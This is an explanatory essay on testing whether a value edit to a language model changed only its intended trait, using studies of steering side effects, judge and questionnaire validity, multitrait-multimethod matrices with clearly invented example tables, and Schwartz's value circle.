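# Showing that a value edit changed only the intended trait in a language model

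## What a value edit is and what has to be shown

A value edit is a deliberate change to a language model that alters what it favors in its answers or how it weighs one consideration against another. Different users can want different emphases from the same model. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about nuclear power, where an economist wants costs and timelines, while an advocate of environmental justice wants to know which communities will live next to the plants. A value edit can shift the emphasis without training a new model.

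Such edits often change behaviors that developers didn't intend to change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered 67 behaviors, from conciseness to the handling of safety-sensitive requests, one at a time in three models. Steering one behavior shifted roughly 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. A developer who reports that an edit changed only the intended trait therefore needs evidence that other traits did not change.

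The makers of a value edit have to show that it is selective, meaning that it changes the target trait and whatever they declared would follow from that change, but changes nothing else by more than a stated margin. Non-target traits are the other dispositions they measure to see whether the edit disturbed them. Psychologists faced a related problem with personality tests in the 1950s, and one of their tools can also be used for models. This tool, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, is a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways.

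### Three ways to edit a value

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these numbers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers being transformed are the model's activations, and they change with the input. The weights are the numbers inside the layers that determine how each layer transforms the activations. Training sets the weights, and after that they stay the same for every input.

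**Activation steering** leaves the weights alone and adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the direction (a list of numbers with the same length as h), and α is the strength. At α = 0 the model runs as before, and a larger α changes the activation more.

The direction v comes from contrasting examples. The simplest method, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes as Activation Addition, runs two opposed prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one set from the other. Contrastive Activation Addition does the same for many pairs and averages the differences. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used whole responses. They instructed a model to express a trait, instructed it not to, and took the difference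 between the average activations of the two sets of responses. In each method, v includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, whether or not it belongs to the trait. If the examples of independent-minded advice are also blunter than the others, v will include bluntness too.

**Weight editing** computes a small change to a model's weights and applies it. The technique grew out of knowledge editing, in which researchers overwrite single facts, for example to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. One well-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), adds a rank-one matrix to the weights of one layer. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) applied ROME and several other methods to moral judgments. One of its edits aims to make a model describe cheating on an exam as a mark of "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

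*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal edit of this kind as one where f*(x) = f(x) for every input x outside the set that the edit targets, with f the original model and f* the edited one. Researchers who edit knowledge in models check this with locality scores, which measure how much of the model's behavior on unrelated inputs stays the same. The constraint makes sense for a single fact, since one can say fairly well which questions concern the Eiffel Tower. A value has no such boundary, because a preference for letting people decide for themselves affects advice about careers, marriages, diets and countless questions that nobody has written down. The workable requirement for a value edit is therefore that the model's other traits, rather than its outputs on all other inputs, stay the same within a margin.

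**Fine-tuning** is further training on examples of the wanted behavior. It also changes the weights, but in many small steps rather than one calculated insertion. A common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains only a small set of added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. They trained for ten passes over a dataset organized around human values, which took up to six hours per value. Fine-tuning has the same weakness as contrast-based steering, because the model can pick up any regularity in the examples, including ones their writers never noticed.

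These three types of edit overlap. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering direction into small updates to individual components of the weights. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent wrote a steering vector into a small model's weights, together with a detector, so that the vector acts only when the detector fires. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that fine-tuning, when set up properly, is a leading method of model editing. An edit's type is therefore a poor guide to how selective it is, and so is its size. The agent's edits in *Scalpel and Brush* changed at most 0.0084% of the weights, but this doesn't show that their effects were narrow, since Huang and colleagues found that a single targeted edit could shift a model's moral judgments across many unrelated scenarios.

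Instructions in the prompt can also change what a model favors, but they are not value edits because they leave the model itself unchanged. They are still a hard baseline to beat. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two models and found that no form of activation steering expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

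### Traits, values and behaviors

In this field, a behavior is something an observer can find in a model's output, such as a refusal, a recommendation, or a warning. A trait is a tendency to produce one kind of behavior across many prompts. A value is a trait that shows in what the model prioritizes when considerations conflict. None of these terms implies that the model feels or wants anything. Zeng and colleagues define their traits entirely by how strongly the model's responses express them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses "I tend to" instead of "I feel" in its questionnaire items.

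Many studies take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges basic human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. For example, self-direction, or choosing one's own course, sits opposite conformity, as Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) note in *Steering Geometry*, a study of steering vectors.

The running example is self-direction. Suppose a company runs a model that advises people on personal choices, and finds that it defers too much to authority. A student writes that she has a place at a design college and wants to take it, but her parents and school counselor favor accounting. The model replies that they probably know best. The company makes a value edit to raise self-direction. The edit appears to have worked, because the model now asks the student what she wants from the next few years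 and treats her elders' opinion as one consideration among several.

The model could also give that answer because the edit made it less restrained in general, so that it now objects less, warns less and goes along more readily with whatever the user seems to prefer. This is called broad loosening, and it can pass for a change in one value. The student would get much the same reply in either case, but a user who wants to stop a prescribed medicine without telling the doctor might get a different reply from a broadly loosened model than from one in which only the intended value changed.

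### Judges, questionnaires and choices

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric. Ong and colleagues had one judge rate every answer on all 67 behaviors, on a scale from 1 to 4. A second judge from a different model family re-rated a subset, and its scores closely matched the first judge's (a rank correlation of 0.93). Two judges can still share a bias. Contreras found that judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

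A questionnaire presents the model with statements about typical conduct and records how much it agrees with each. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it measures how the model describes itself, which may not match its behavior.

A task choice is the option a model picks when it is put in a particular situation. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) includes a sycophancy task in which the model answers a moral dilemma, then answers it again after being shown a user's contrary opinion. The score depends on whether the model switches sides.

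For the company's edit, a judge could rate the advice for deference to authority, and the model could answer a questionnaire about whether it tends to side with parents and experts. The model could also choose between two draft replies to the student.

### The claim in four parts

"Only the intended trait changed" packs together four statements:

1. The target trait moved.
2. It moved on more than one kind of measure.
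3. The non-target traits stayed within a margin, fixed before the test, that counts as no change.
4. No rival explanation fits the results as well.

A good score on the target supports the first statement and leaves the rest open.

A value edit should be tested with more than one kind of measure, because a model's answers about itself can differ from its behavior. Han and colleagues prompted models to adopt an agreeable persona, and the models' questionnaire scores for agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95). Studies of humans suggest that sycophancy should rise too, but in a choice task it barely changed (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Models need not share the human link between agreeableness and sycophancy, so Contreras wrote 300 new items about things language models actually do, such as refusing too much or adding needless disclaimers, and compared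 25 models' answers with human ratings of their behavior. The average correlation was 0.09. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports were a poor guide to behavior, even to choices in scenarios built from the statements the models had rated.

I would not throw questionnaires out on this evidence.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examines whether the gap between models' questionnaire answers and their behavior comes from the models or from the broad personality inventories used in much of the earlier work. It tests narrower questions, asked in the same conversation as the task. But a questionnaire score alone cannot show that an edit changed what a model does.

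Weight edits can fail the same demand by changing the model's judgment largely for the edited wording. When Ripa and Davies edited a moral judgment with ROME, the model gave the new judgment essentially every time on the edited sentence. The success rate fell to 27% when they reworded the action, for example from "cheating on an exam" to something like "bending the rules during an exam". Their main model, GPT2-XL, is old and small, so the exact figure may not hold for current systems, but a test that reuses the edited wording would miss the problem in any model.

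As for non-target traits, a target score contains no information about them at all. Pan and colleagues show how far the two can come apart. They asked judges which of two answers, one steered and one not, placed more emphasis on a given value, so that 50% means no difference. Their plain steering method won 55.2% of comparisons on the target value, and a corrected version won 56.8%, which is nearly the same. On the other values the plain method scored 49.4% and the corrected one 42.9%. Pan and colleagues count this as a gain, because their summary measure subtracts the second kind of score from the first. By the standard of selectivity it looks more like a loss: the corrected edit pushed the other values down, while the plain one left them, on average, about where they were. (An average can also hide values that rose and fell by similar amounts.)

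Making an edit stronger does not help isolate the intended trait. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that side effects generally grow as the edit succeeds more on its target, so a high target score is a reason to check more carefully for other changes.

Ruling out rival explanations is the hardest part, because they can produce the same result that the makers hoped for. In the neuron-editing study by Yang and colleagues, rescaling the activity of a few neurons raised the success rate for the value of achievement from 6% to 52%. The judge was told to count an answer as a success if it favors the value, and as a failure if it weighs pros and cons. In all four sample questions in the paper, answering yes favors the value. One asks whether Hannah should work towards becoming a partner at her firm, and another asks whether Ava should attend the celebrity chef's class. An edit that only made the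 model more likely to say yes would therefore score well on achievement, and also on hedonism, benevolence and conformity.

In the study's control, editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the scores close to the original model's. Disturbance alone therefore does not explain the gain, but a new tendency to say yes still might. Each edit also raised values it did not target, on average by about 40% of what a direct edit of those values achieved, and a general tendency to say yes would produce this. However, most of the spread was among related values, which such a tendency would not explain.

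The company with the advice model is in the same position. It needs prompts on which greater self-direction and a general loss of restraint would produce different replies, such as a request for dangerous instructions or a user who insists on a false date. More letters from students torn between design and accounting will not help, because either change would produce the same replies to them. If the edit affected only self-direction in personal choices, the model's answers to the dangerous request and the false date should not change.

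## Checking that the measures can tell one trait from another

The company editing its advice model wants to report that self-direction rose while truthfulness and other traits did not change. Suppose one LLM judge scores both self-direction and truthfulness, and gives friendly, polished answers high marks on whatever trait the rubric names. An edit that only made the answers friendlier would then raise both scores. If an edit raised self-direction, reduced truthfulness and also made the answers friendlier, the truthfulness score could stay flat because the friendlier tone would offset the loss. The company therefore has to check, before it runs the edit, that its measures can distinguish the two traits.

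The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations that psychologists use to check whether measures can tell one trait from another. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. For example, a classmate's rating of a pupil's honesty depends on how honest the pupil is, but also on how much the classmate likes the pupil. Researchers can't separate these two influences with only one trait and one method, so the matrix needs at least two of each.

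A correlation runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across a set of units. In psychology the units are usually people. For language models they can be different models, one model playing different personas, or different texts. The choice of units largely determines which conclusions a study can support.

### One matrix that passes and one that fails

Suppose the company runs its model under 200 different sets of instructions, so that it behaves like 200 somewhat different advisers. It measures self-direction and truthfulness in each adviser, once with a questionnaire and once with a judge that reads the advice. Here are some invented results:

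| | Self-direction, questionnaire | Truthfulness, questionnaire | Self-direction, judge | Truthfulness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Truthfulness, questionnaire | 0.25 | (0.82) | | |
| Self-direction, judge | **0.60** | 0.18 | (0.75) | |
| Truthfulness, judge | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.30 | (0.78) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities, or how well a measure agrees with itself when the company repeats it. The bold values form the validity diagonal and are correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait. The values 0.25 and 0.30 are correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which Campbell and Fiske call "heterotrait-monomethod". The values 0.15 and 0.18 are correlations between different traits measured by different methods ("heterotrait-heteromethod").

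Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. The values on the validity diagonal should be significantly different from zero, and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits that share a method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

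Meeting criterion 1 is evidence of convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity.

This table passes. The two methods agree on self-direction (0.60) and on truthfulness (0.55), and both correlations are far above zero. They also exceed the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method (0.15 and 0.18) and those between different traits measured by the same method (0.25 and 0.30). An adviser's self-direction score from the judge therefore predicts its self-direction score on the questionnaire better than it predicts its truthfulness score from the same judge. Finally, the two traits have a weak positive correlation in every part of the table. This last check is limited because two traits give only one relationship to compare. With three or more, the company could check whether the same pairs of traits are strongly or weakly correlated in every part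 of the table.

Now suppose the results had come out like this:

| | Self-direction, questionnaire | Truthfulness, questionnaire | Self-direction, judge | Truthfulness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Truthfulness, questionnaire | 0.68 | (0.82) | | |
| Self-direction, judge | **0.30** | 0.27 | (0.75) | |
| Truthfulness, judge | 0.24 | **0.25** | 0.72 | (0.78) |

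With 200 advisers, even a correlation of 0.25 is clearly different from zero, so a company that stopped at the first criterion could report that its methods agree. Truthfulness fails the second criterion, because its questionnaire score correlates slightly better with the judge's score for self-direction (0.27) than with the judge's score for truthfulness (0.25). Self-direction meets that criterion by only 0.03. Both traits fail the third criterion, because 0.30 and 0.25 are far below 0.68 and 0.72. The fourth criterion is met, since the traits correlate positively throughout, but the correlation drops from about 0.7 within a method to about 0.25 across methods. Campbell and Fiske treat such a drop as a sign of shared method variance, which is variation in scores that comes from the method of measurement rather than the trait.

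The reliabilities in the two tables are identical. A company that checked only whether its scores were repeatable would see no difference between them.

Most of the real matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected looked more like the second table. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the ratings of honesty correlated with a word-association test of honesty at only 0.12. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" when a general impression of a person influences ratings of separate qualities. Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, after finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63. Behavioral measures could also fail to separate traits. When a researcher used an activity wheel to measure both hunger and thirst in animals, the two measures correlated at 0.87, about as highly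 as each correlated with itself.

This kind of check can cast doubt on whether a test measures a separate trait at all. A test of "social intelligence" from the same period had parts that involved memory, comprehension and vocabulary. These parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, no higher than they correlated with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so the scores gave no evidence of a separate ability. A rubric for "self-direction" could have the same defect if its scores followed general helpfulness.

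The two methods also have to differ substantially. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Two LLM judges with the same rubric are near the reliability end, so their agreement shows mainly that the score is repeatable. Whether something counts as method or trait also depends on the study's purpose. A tendency to say yes is a nuisance in a questionnaire about self-direction, but it is the trait of interest in a study of acquiescence.

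### Noisy measures and later refinements

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero. If r is the observed correlation, and r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the standard correction is

r / √(r₁ × r₂)

After correction for unreliability, an observed correlation of 0.42 between measures with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 becomes 0.42 / √0.42, or about 0.65. The correction matters most when a low correlation is used as evidence that two traits are distinct. If both reliabilities were only 0.5, the corrected value would be 0.84, and the traits would have looked fairly distinct at 0.42 mostly because of noise. Poor measures can thus seem to have discriminant validity because noise weakens their correlations with everything.

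The correction removes only random error. A judge's bias toward friendly answers recurs every time the judge scores them, so it counts toward reliability, and the correction makes its effect look larger. In the failing table, the correction raises the correlation between the judge's two scores from 0.72 to 0.94.

Campbell and Fiske compared raw correlations by eye. Later psychologists expressed the same ideas as factor models, which treat each score as the sum of a trait, a method and random error, and estimate the size of each part. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the model closest to the 1959 logic often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible results such as negative variances, even on simulated data built to suit it. They propose keeping the original criteria but applying them to correlations between latent variables,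 each estimated from several questions, which removes random error from the correlations. Their approach also gives every comparison a standard error, so researchers can test statistically whether one correlation is higher than another. They demonstrated it on answers and test results from 18,047 students, but a test on a few dozen models would be much less precise.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio is simpler because it reduces the comparison to a single number. It divides the average correlation between measures of different traits by the average correlation between measures of the same trait (usually a geometric mean). A value near 1 means that the measures do not separate the traits, and researchers often treat anything above 0.85 as a failure. Using only correlations across methods, the ratio is 0.29 for the first invented table and 0.93 for the second. The ratio largely cancels the effect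 of noise, but it can't detect a flaw that both methods share.

### Questionnaires, personas and models

In the best-known application to language models, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two tests of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), one with 300 items and one with 44. For each model, they simulated 1,250 respondents by combining 50 short self-descriptions (with lines such as "My favorite holiday is Halloween") with different wordings of the instructions and the answer scale. They then correlated the scores across these respondents, and required the correlations between the two tests to be at least 0.40 higher on average for the same trait than for different traits.

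Five of the 18 models met this standard. The largest, Flan-PaLM 540B, had an average same-trait correlation of 0.90 and a gap of 0.51. GPT-3.5 Turbo's same-trait correlation was nearly as high, at 0.84, but its gap was only 0.28, so its scores for supposedly different traits still correlated at about 0.56. Anyone who looked only at same-trait correlations would have ranked the two models close together. Models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, mostly showed no agreement between the tests.

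An average gap can be looser than the 1959 criteria because it can hide one poorly measured trait. In the smallest Flan-PaLM model, the two tests correlated above 0.80 for neuroticism but below 0.40 for openness. The average can also be stricter, because it can reject a model that passes trait by trait. Llama 2-Chat 70B missed the threshold by 0.01, although each of its five same-trait correlations was the highest in its row and column. The company would do better to publish the whole table of correlations.

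The design's main limitation is that both methods are rating-scale questionnaires, answered by the same model under the same self-descriptions. The study shows that scores on two questionnaires can change in similar ways, separately for each trait, when the surrounding prompt changes. The correlations between those scores do not show that either questionnaire tracks what a model does.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used more varied methods. Models played 75 well-known fictional characters and public figures. Each persona filled in a questionnaire, chose between courses of action in 30 everyday situations, and wrote answers to 18 open questions. The choices had preset scores, and an LLM judge scored the open answers. The researchers measured six narrow traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness,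 and correlated the scores across the 75 personas.

Zhang and colleagues ran 360 tests of three of the four criteria. The same-trait correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. It was higher than the correlations that shared neither trait nor method in 79%, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. All three criteria held in 68%. These results are much better than most of the human data from 1959, but the pass rates varied by trait. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time. For creative imagination, the same-trait correlation was higher than the correlations across methods in only 33% of tests, and higher than those within a method in only 18%. A good overall pass rate therefore doesn't show that the measures can distinguish any particular trait, and the company would need to see the results for truthfulness itself.

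The study also tested whether each persona's questionnaire answers fit its own behavior better than that of the other 74 personas, as they should if the scores capture something specific to the persona. Matching answers to behavior this way identified the right persona about 15% of the time for the situational choices and 10% for the open answers, against 1.3% by chance, so the profiles are detectable but still far from distinctive.

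All the scores came from the same model reading the same description. Questionnaire scores correlated with situational choices at 0.80, but with outside votes on the personas' traits at only 0.62. Part of this difference is probably because the votes are coarse, and part may be because of biases that affect the model's answers in every format. Zhang and colleagues say their checks cannot rule out such shared bias.

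Contreras correlated across 25 models that played no personas, and the average correlation between their self-reports and human ratings of their behavior was the 0.09 already mentioned. Noise in the human ratings does not explain this low average. After correction for unreliability, the correlations for four of the five traits were still between -0.18 and 0.26. Only verbosity showed a sizable correlation, at 0.40 before correction and 0.71 after. Guardedness, a model's tendency to be cautious and to refuse ambiguous requests, is the clearest example of the mismatch. Human raters measured it more reliably than any other trait and agreed with LLM judges about it at 0.63, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at -0.14. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

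Contreras had models self-report the same tendencies in two formats, direct statements and small scenarios, and the two resulting rankings of the models were unrelated.

I think the difference in units explains much of why agreement is near 0.8 in one study and near zero in the other. A persona description is a strong instruction, and the model reads it before the questionnaire and again before each behavioral task, so it shifts all the scores. Nothing comparable links an ordinary model's self-description to its behavior. Contreras suggests that developers' training shapes how models describe themselves without making the description match what they do.

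The company will compare one model before and after an edit, which neither design does exactly. The model won't be given a description of the change, so the company can't assume that its questionnaire will work as well as it does with personas. The result across 25 models also doesn't prove that a questionnaire would miss a change within one model, because those models differ in many ways at once and a sample of 25 leaves wide margins of error. The safest course is to validate the measures on variants of the company's own model that differ about as subtly as the edited version will.

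### Judges and good impressions

Replacing the questionnaire with a judge solves only part of the problem. Across Contreras's five traits, judges' and humans' ratings of the models correlated at 0.51 on average, so judges pick up much of what people see. But on responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 and with the humans' at only 0.18. This result could be chance, since it is one of several comparisons and has a p-value of 0.04. If it is real, LLM judges' ratings and models' self-reports both reflect some idea of a good assistant that people do not share. The link between self-reports and judges' ratings remained after controlling for the length and formatting of answers.

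So the 0.60 in the company's first table might not reflect agreement between independent methods. The company would be wise to add a third method that relies on neither self-description nor an LLM's opinion, such as choices with preset scores or human ratings.

Models can fail at the more basic task of recognizing a value in a text. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models which of Schwartz's ten values was the main one expressed in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models picked the reference answer 68% of the time. In about half of the errors, they chose a value next to the correct one on Schwartz's circle. They also made some mistakes mostly in one direction. They labeled universalism (concern for all people and nature) as benevolence (concern for those close by) in 29.5% of cases, and benevolence as universalism in 2.9%. One model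 labeled achievement as self-direction 41% of the time.

Human annotators found the task hard as well, and two of them chose the same value for only 62% of the texts. The units here are texts, so the study does not show which values the models themselves favor. It does show that a judge could mistake one value for another. An edit that raised achievement could then appear in the scores as a rise in self-direction, and the company would be wrong about which value it had changed.

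Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. They used two methods to score 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 traits, including the Big Five and Schwartz's values. One method extracted features from each post with word lists, and the other used a language model. In both, GPT-4o then used the features to answer questionnaires as if it were the post's author. Across posts, the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.06 on average and never above 0.12. Scores for different traits correlated about as weakly. For practical purposes, the two methods therefore fail the first criterion, even though GPT-4o did the final scoring in both.

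Harry and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture the same traits with different calibration, because the average correlation between a post's 26-trait profile under one method and its profile under the other was 0.71. I don't find this convincing. A correlation across posts does not change when one method gives uniformly higher or more spread-out scores, so a simple difference in calibration cannot explain why that correlation was only 0.06. The 0.71 is computed across the 26 traits within each post, so it could arise just because both methods give people in general higher scores on some traits than on others. Matching each post's profile against those of other posts, as Zhang and colleagues did with personas, would show how much of the agreement is specific to the post.

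The scores contain some signal. Both methods rated posts in a forum about suicide as more neurotic, and posts about personal finance as more concerned with security. The scores may be usable for averages over large groups of posts, but they don't support claims about which of 26 traits a particular answer expresses.

Milano and Marocco (2026) give the clearest demonstration of a halo in *Beyond Persona Prompting*. They trained small additions to two language models so that the models would answer questionnaires like people with given Big Five scores. They then gave 1,000 simulated respondents tests of grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. For each test, they compared its correlations with the five traits against those published for humans. The average agreement was 0.87, which looks like strong evidence that the simulated respondents had humanlike traits.

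Milano and Marocco then calculated how closely a good impression alone would match the human results. They wrote down a profile with a plus for each of the four desirable traits and a minus for neuroticism, and reversed the signs for procrastination. This profile contained no information from any model, yet its agreement with the human results was 0.82. On self-esteem and leadership, it did slightly better than the model. Part of the reason is that the agreement between profiles rests on only five numbers, even though the correlations with each trait rest on 1,000 respondents. In the human data, nearly all of these numbers have the signs that a halo would predict.

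To separate the traits from the halo, they used a regression that predicts each test score from all five traits at once. Each coefficient shows what one trait adds beyond what it shares with the others. As expected from research on humans, conscientiousness had the largest coefficient for grit, and extraversion for leadership, in all ten trained versions of the models. The evidence was weaker for self-esteem and procrastination, where the expected trait had the largest coefficient in five and six of the ten versions, respectively. Some halo also remained. Openness correlated with grit at 0.37 among the simulated respondents, compared with 0.08 among humans who answered the same items.

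The company could apply this test by having its judge score a pleasant but irrelevant quality, such as clarity, alongside self-direction and truthfulness. If the judge's self-direction score correlates more strongly with its clarity score than with a different measure of self-direction, it mostly reflects a good general impression.

A measure that fails these checks can't show that an edit was selective. If the judge's scores for self-direction and truthfulness correlate at 0.72 whatever the advisers do, a rise in both doesn't reveal which trait changed, and a flat truthfulness score doesn't show that truthfulness held steady. The company should repair or replace such a measure before it looks at any results from the edit. Passing the checks makes a measure usable but doesn't show that the edit was selective, since even if a judge can separate self-direction from truthfulness, its scores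 may still show that the edit changed both.

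## Stating in advance which other values may move

Suppose the company's measures pass these checks, and the edited model then scores higher on self-direction and lower on conformity. Some fall in conformity is part of what the company wanted, because the student's own wish to study design can't count for more unless her parents' preference for accounting counts for less. "Only the intended trait changed" must therefore allow for other changes that the company declared in advance would follow from the edit.

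The company has to declare these changes beforehand so that the results can contradict its prediction. Afterward, it could explain almost any result. It could call a fall in conformity a natural consequence of more self-direction, or argue that a rise shows the model now takes more care to keep the peace in the student's family.

Experiments confirm that values move together. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), models steered toward two opposed values at once tended to favor one at the expense of the other. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) had four models judge actions in everyday scenes before and after an intervention on one value. They intervened mostly through prompts, and in one model also through fine-tuning. Which other values moved together depended on the value they targeted, so the company can't reuse a list of expected changes written for an edit of a different value.

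Some of these links between values can come from how the values are measured. If a test makes the model choose between a reply that favors self-direction and one that favors conformity, a higher score for one necessarily means a lower score for the other. Rating the two values separately avoids this.

### What Schwartz's circle predicts

Researchers often take their expectations from Schwartz's circle of ten values. In order, they are self-direction, stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Self-direction and stimulation form openness to change, which lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Achievement and power form self-enhancement, which lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism sits between openness to change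 and self-enhancement. Schwartz based the arrangement on questionnaires from many countries. People who prioritize one value tend to prioritize its neighbors too, and to give low priority to the values across the circle.

For the advice model, the circle predicts that an edit toward self-direction will raise stimulation and universalism, and lower security, conformity and tradition. Abootorabi and colleagues put numbers on such predictions. They use a finer version of the circle with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart, and give each pair a predicted similarity of

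cos(18° × k)

where k is the number of steps between the two values by the shorter route. A result of 1 means full compatibility, and -1 means full opposition. This version splits self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action. For freedom of action, the formula gives 0.95 for stimulation, -0.59 for personal security, -0.81 for the security of society and -1 for obedience to rules.

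The circle is much less useful for values that are neither near the target nor opposite it. Caring for people close by, a form of benevolence, gets -0.31 on the 20-value circle. On a circle of the ten broad values, evenly spaced, benevolence is two steps from self-direction and gets +0.31. The sign depends on how finely the theory divides the values, so the company shouldn't use the circle to predict what will happen to benevolence.

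The circle summarizes differences between people. It shows that people who prize independence tend to care less about rules, but it doesn't show that making someone more independent would reduce that person's respect for rules. Applying the circle to an edited model is a further step, so its predictions are first guesses.

### Sorting the traits before the edit

The company can draft its list from the circle, but it should settle each entry by asking what it wants the model to do. One possible list looks like this:

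| Trait | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in personal choices | Should rise | Target of the edit |
| Stimulation | Should rise | Next to self-direction on the circle |
| Conformity to parents and counselors | Should fall | Opposite on the circle, and part of the goal |
| Tradition in career and family advice | Should fall | Opposite on the circle |
| Weight given to a secure job | Should fall | Opposite on the circle, and part of the goal |
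| Warnings about health and safety | Should stay | Users need them whatever they prefer |
| Benevolence | Should stay | The circle gives no clear prediction |
| Truthfulness | Should stay | Advice has to be accurate |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Should stay | Unrelated to personal choices |

The circle predicts a fall in security, but the list allows only part of it. The company wants the model to give a steady income less weight when a student asks about design college, but it doesn't want the model to stop warning users about medicines. It therefore needs to measure the two separately. If the list said only "security should fall", a model that had become less cautious in general would fulfill the prediction.

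The company can't rely on the theory alone to decide which other values may move. For example, a model can encourage users to seek the truth and still get its facts wrong. Truthfulness therefore need not rise with self-direction, even though the 20-value circle places the pursuit of truth right next to self-direction.

A trait belongs under "should stay" unless there is a good reason for it to move, because each exemption weakens the claim that the edit was selective. If a company exempts half the traits, that claim means little. The traits that may move also need limits on how far they go. Conformity, for example, should fall somewhat, but not so far that the model tells every student to ignore her parents.

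The company should also report failed predictions. If self-direction rises but conformity doesn't fall, the model may have learned to talk about independence while still recommending accounting.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) took its expectations from relationships that moral psychologists had already established in people. The researchers steered 14 models along an axis from concern for individuals, such as care and equality, to concerns that bind groups, such as loyalty and authority. They then compared the effects on Schwartz's values and political ideology with those relationships. They needed a vector that contrasted the two sets of concerns directly, because their usual vectors contrasted each concern with non-moral text and so captured its presence but not its opposition to anything else.

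### How far steering follows the circle

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether steering a model toward one value affects other values as the circle predicts. They assembled about 26,000 items covering the 20 values. Each item has a question, an answer that expresses one of the values and a neutral answer. Most of the questions come from arguments about public issues that human annotators had labeled with values. For each value, the researchers sampled 200 items, used 90% to build steering vectors and kept the rest for testing.

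The study compared seven steering methods. Four build a vector from the difference in activations between the two kinds of answer, as Contrastive Activation Addition does. The other three optimize the vector on the model's outputs, so they can produce any direction that makes the model favor the right answer.

They first tested the vectors themselves. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, measured the similarity of each of the 190 pairs, and correlated these similarities with the circle's predictions. To test behavior, they steered toward each value in turn and recorded how much more or less often the model chose the value-expressing answer for every other value. This gave a 20 by 20 transfer table for each method, with 380 cells for side effects. They adjusted each table by two-way centering, grouped the cells by distance on the circle, and scored how steadily the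 average effect declined as the distance grew, with 1 meaning a perfectly steady decline.

| | Model | Built from activation differences | Optimized on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of vector similarities with the circle | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 to 0.50 | -0.05 to 0.11 |
| Gain on the target value, in percentage points | Qwen3.5-9B | 9.4 to 11.7 | 5.5 to 9.6 |
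| | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6 to 19.9 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Decline of side effects with distance | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.33 to 0.83 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 to 0.99 | Below 0 |

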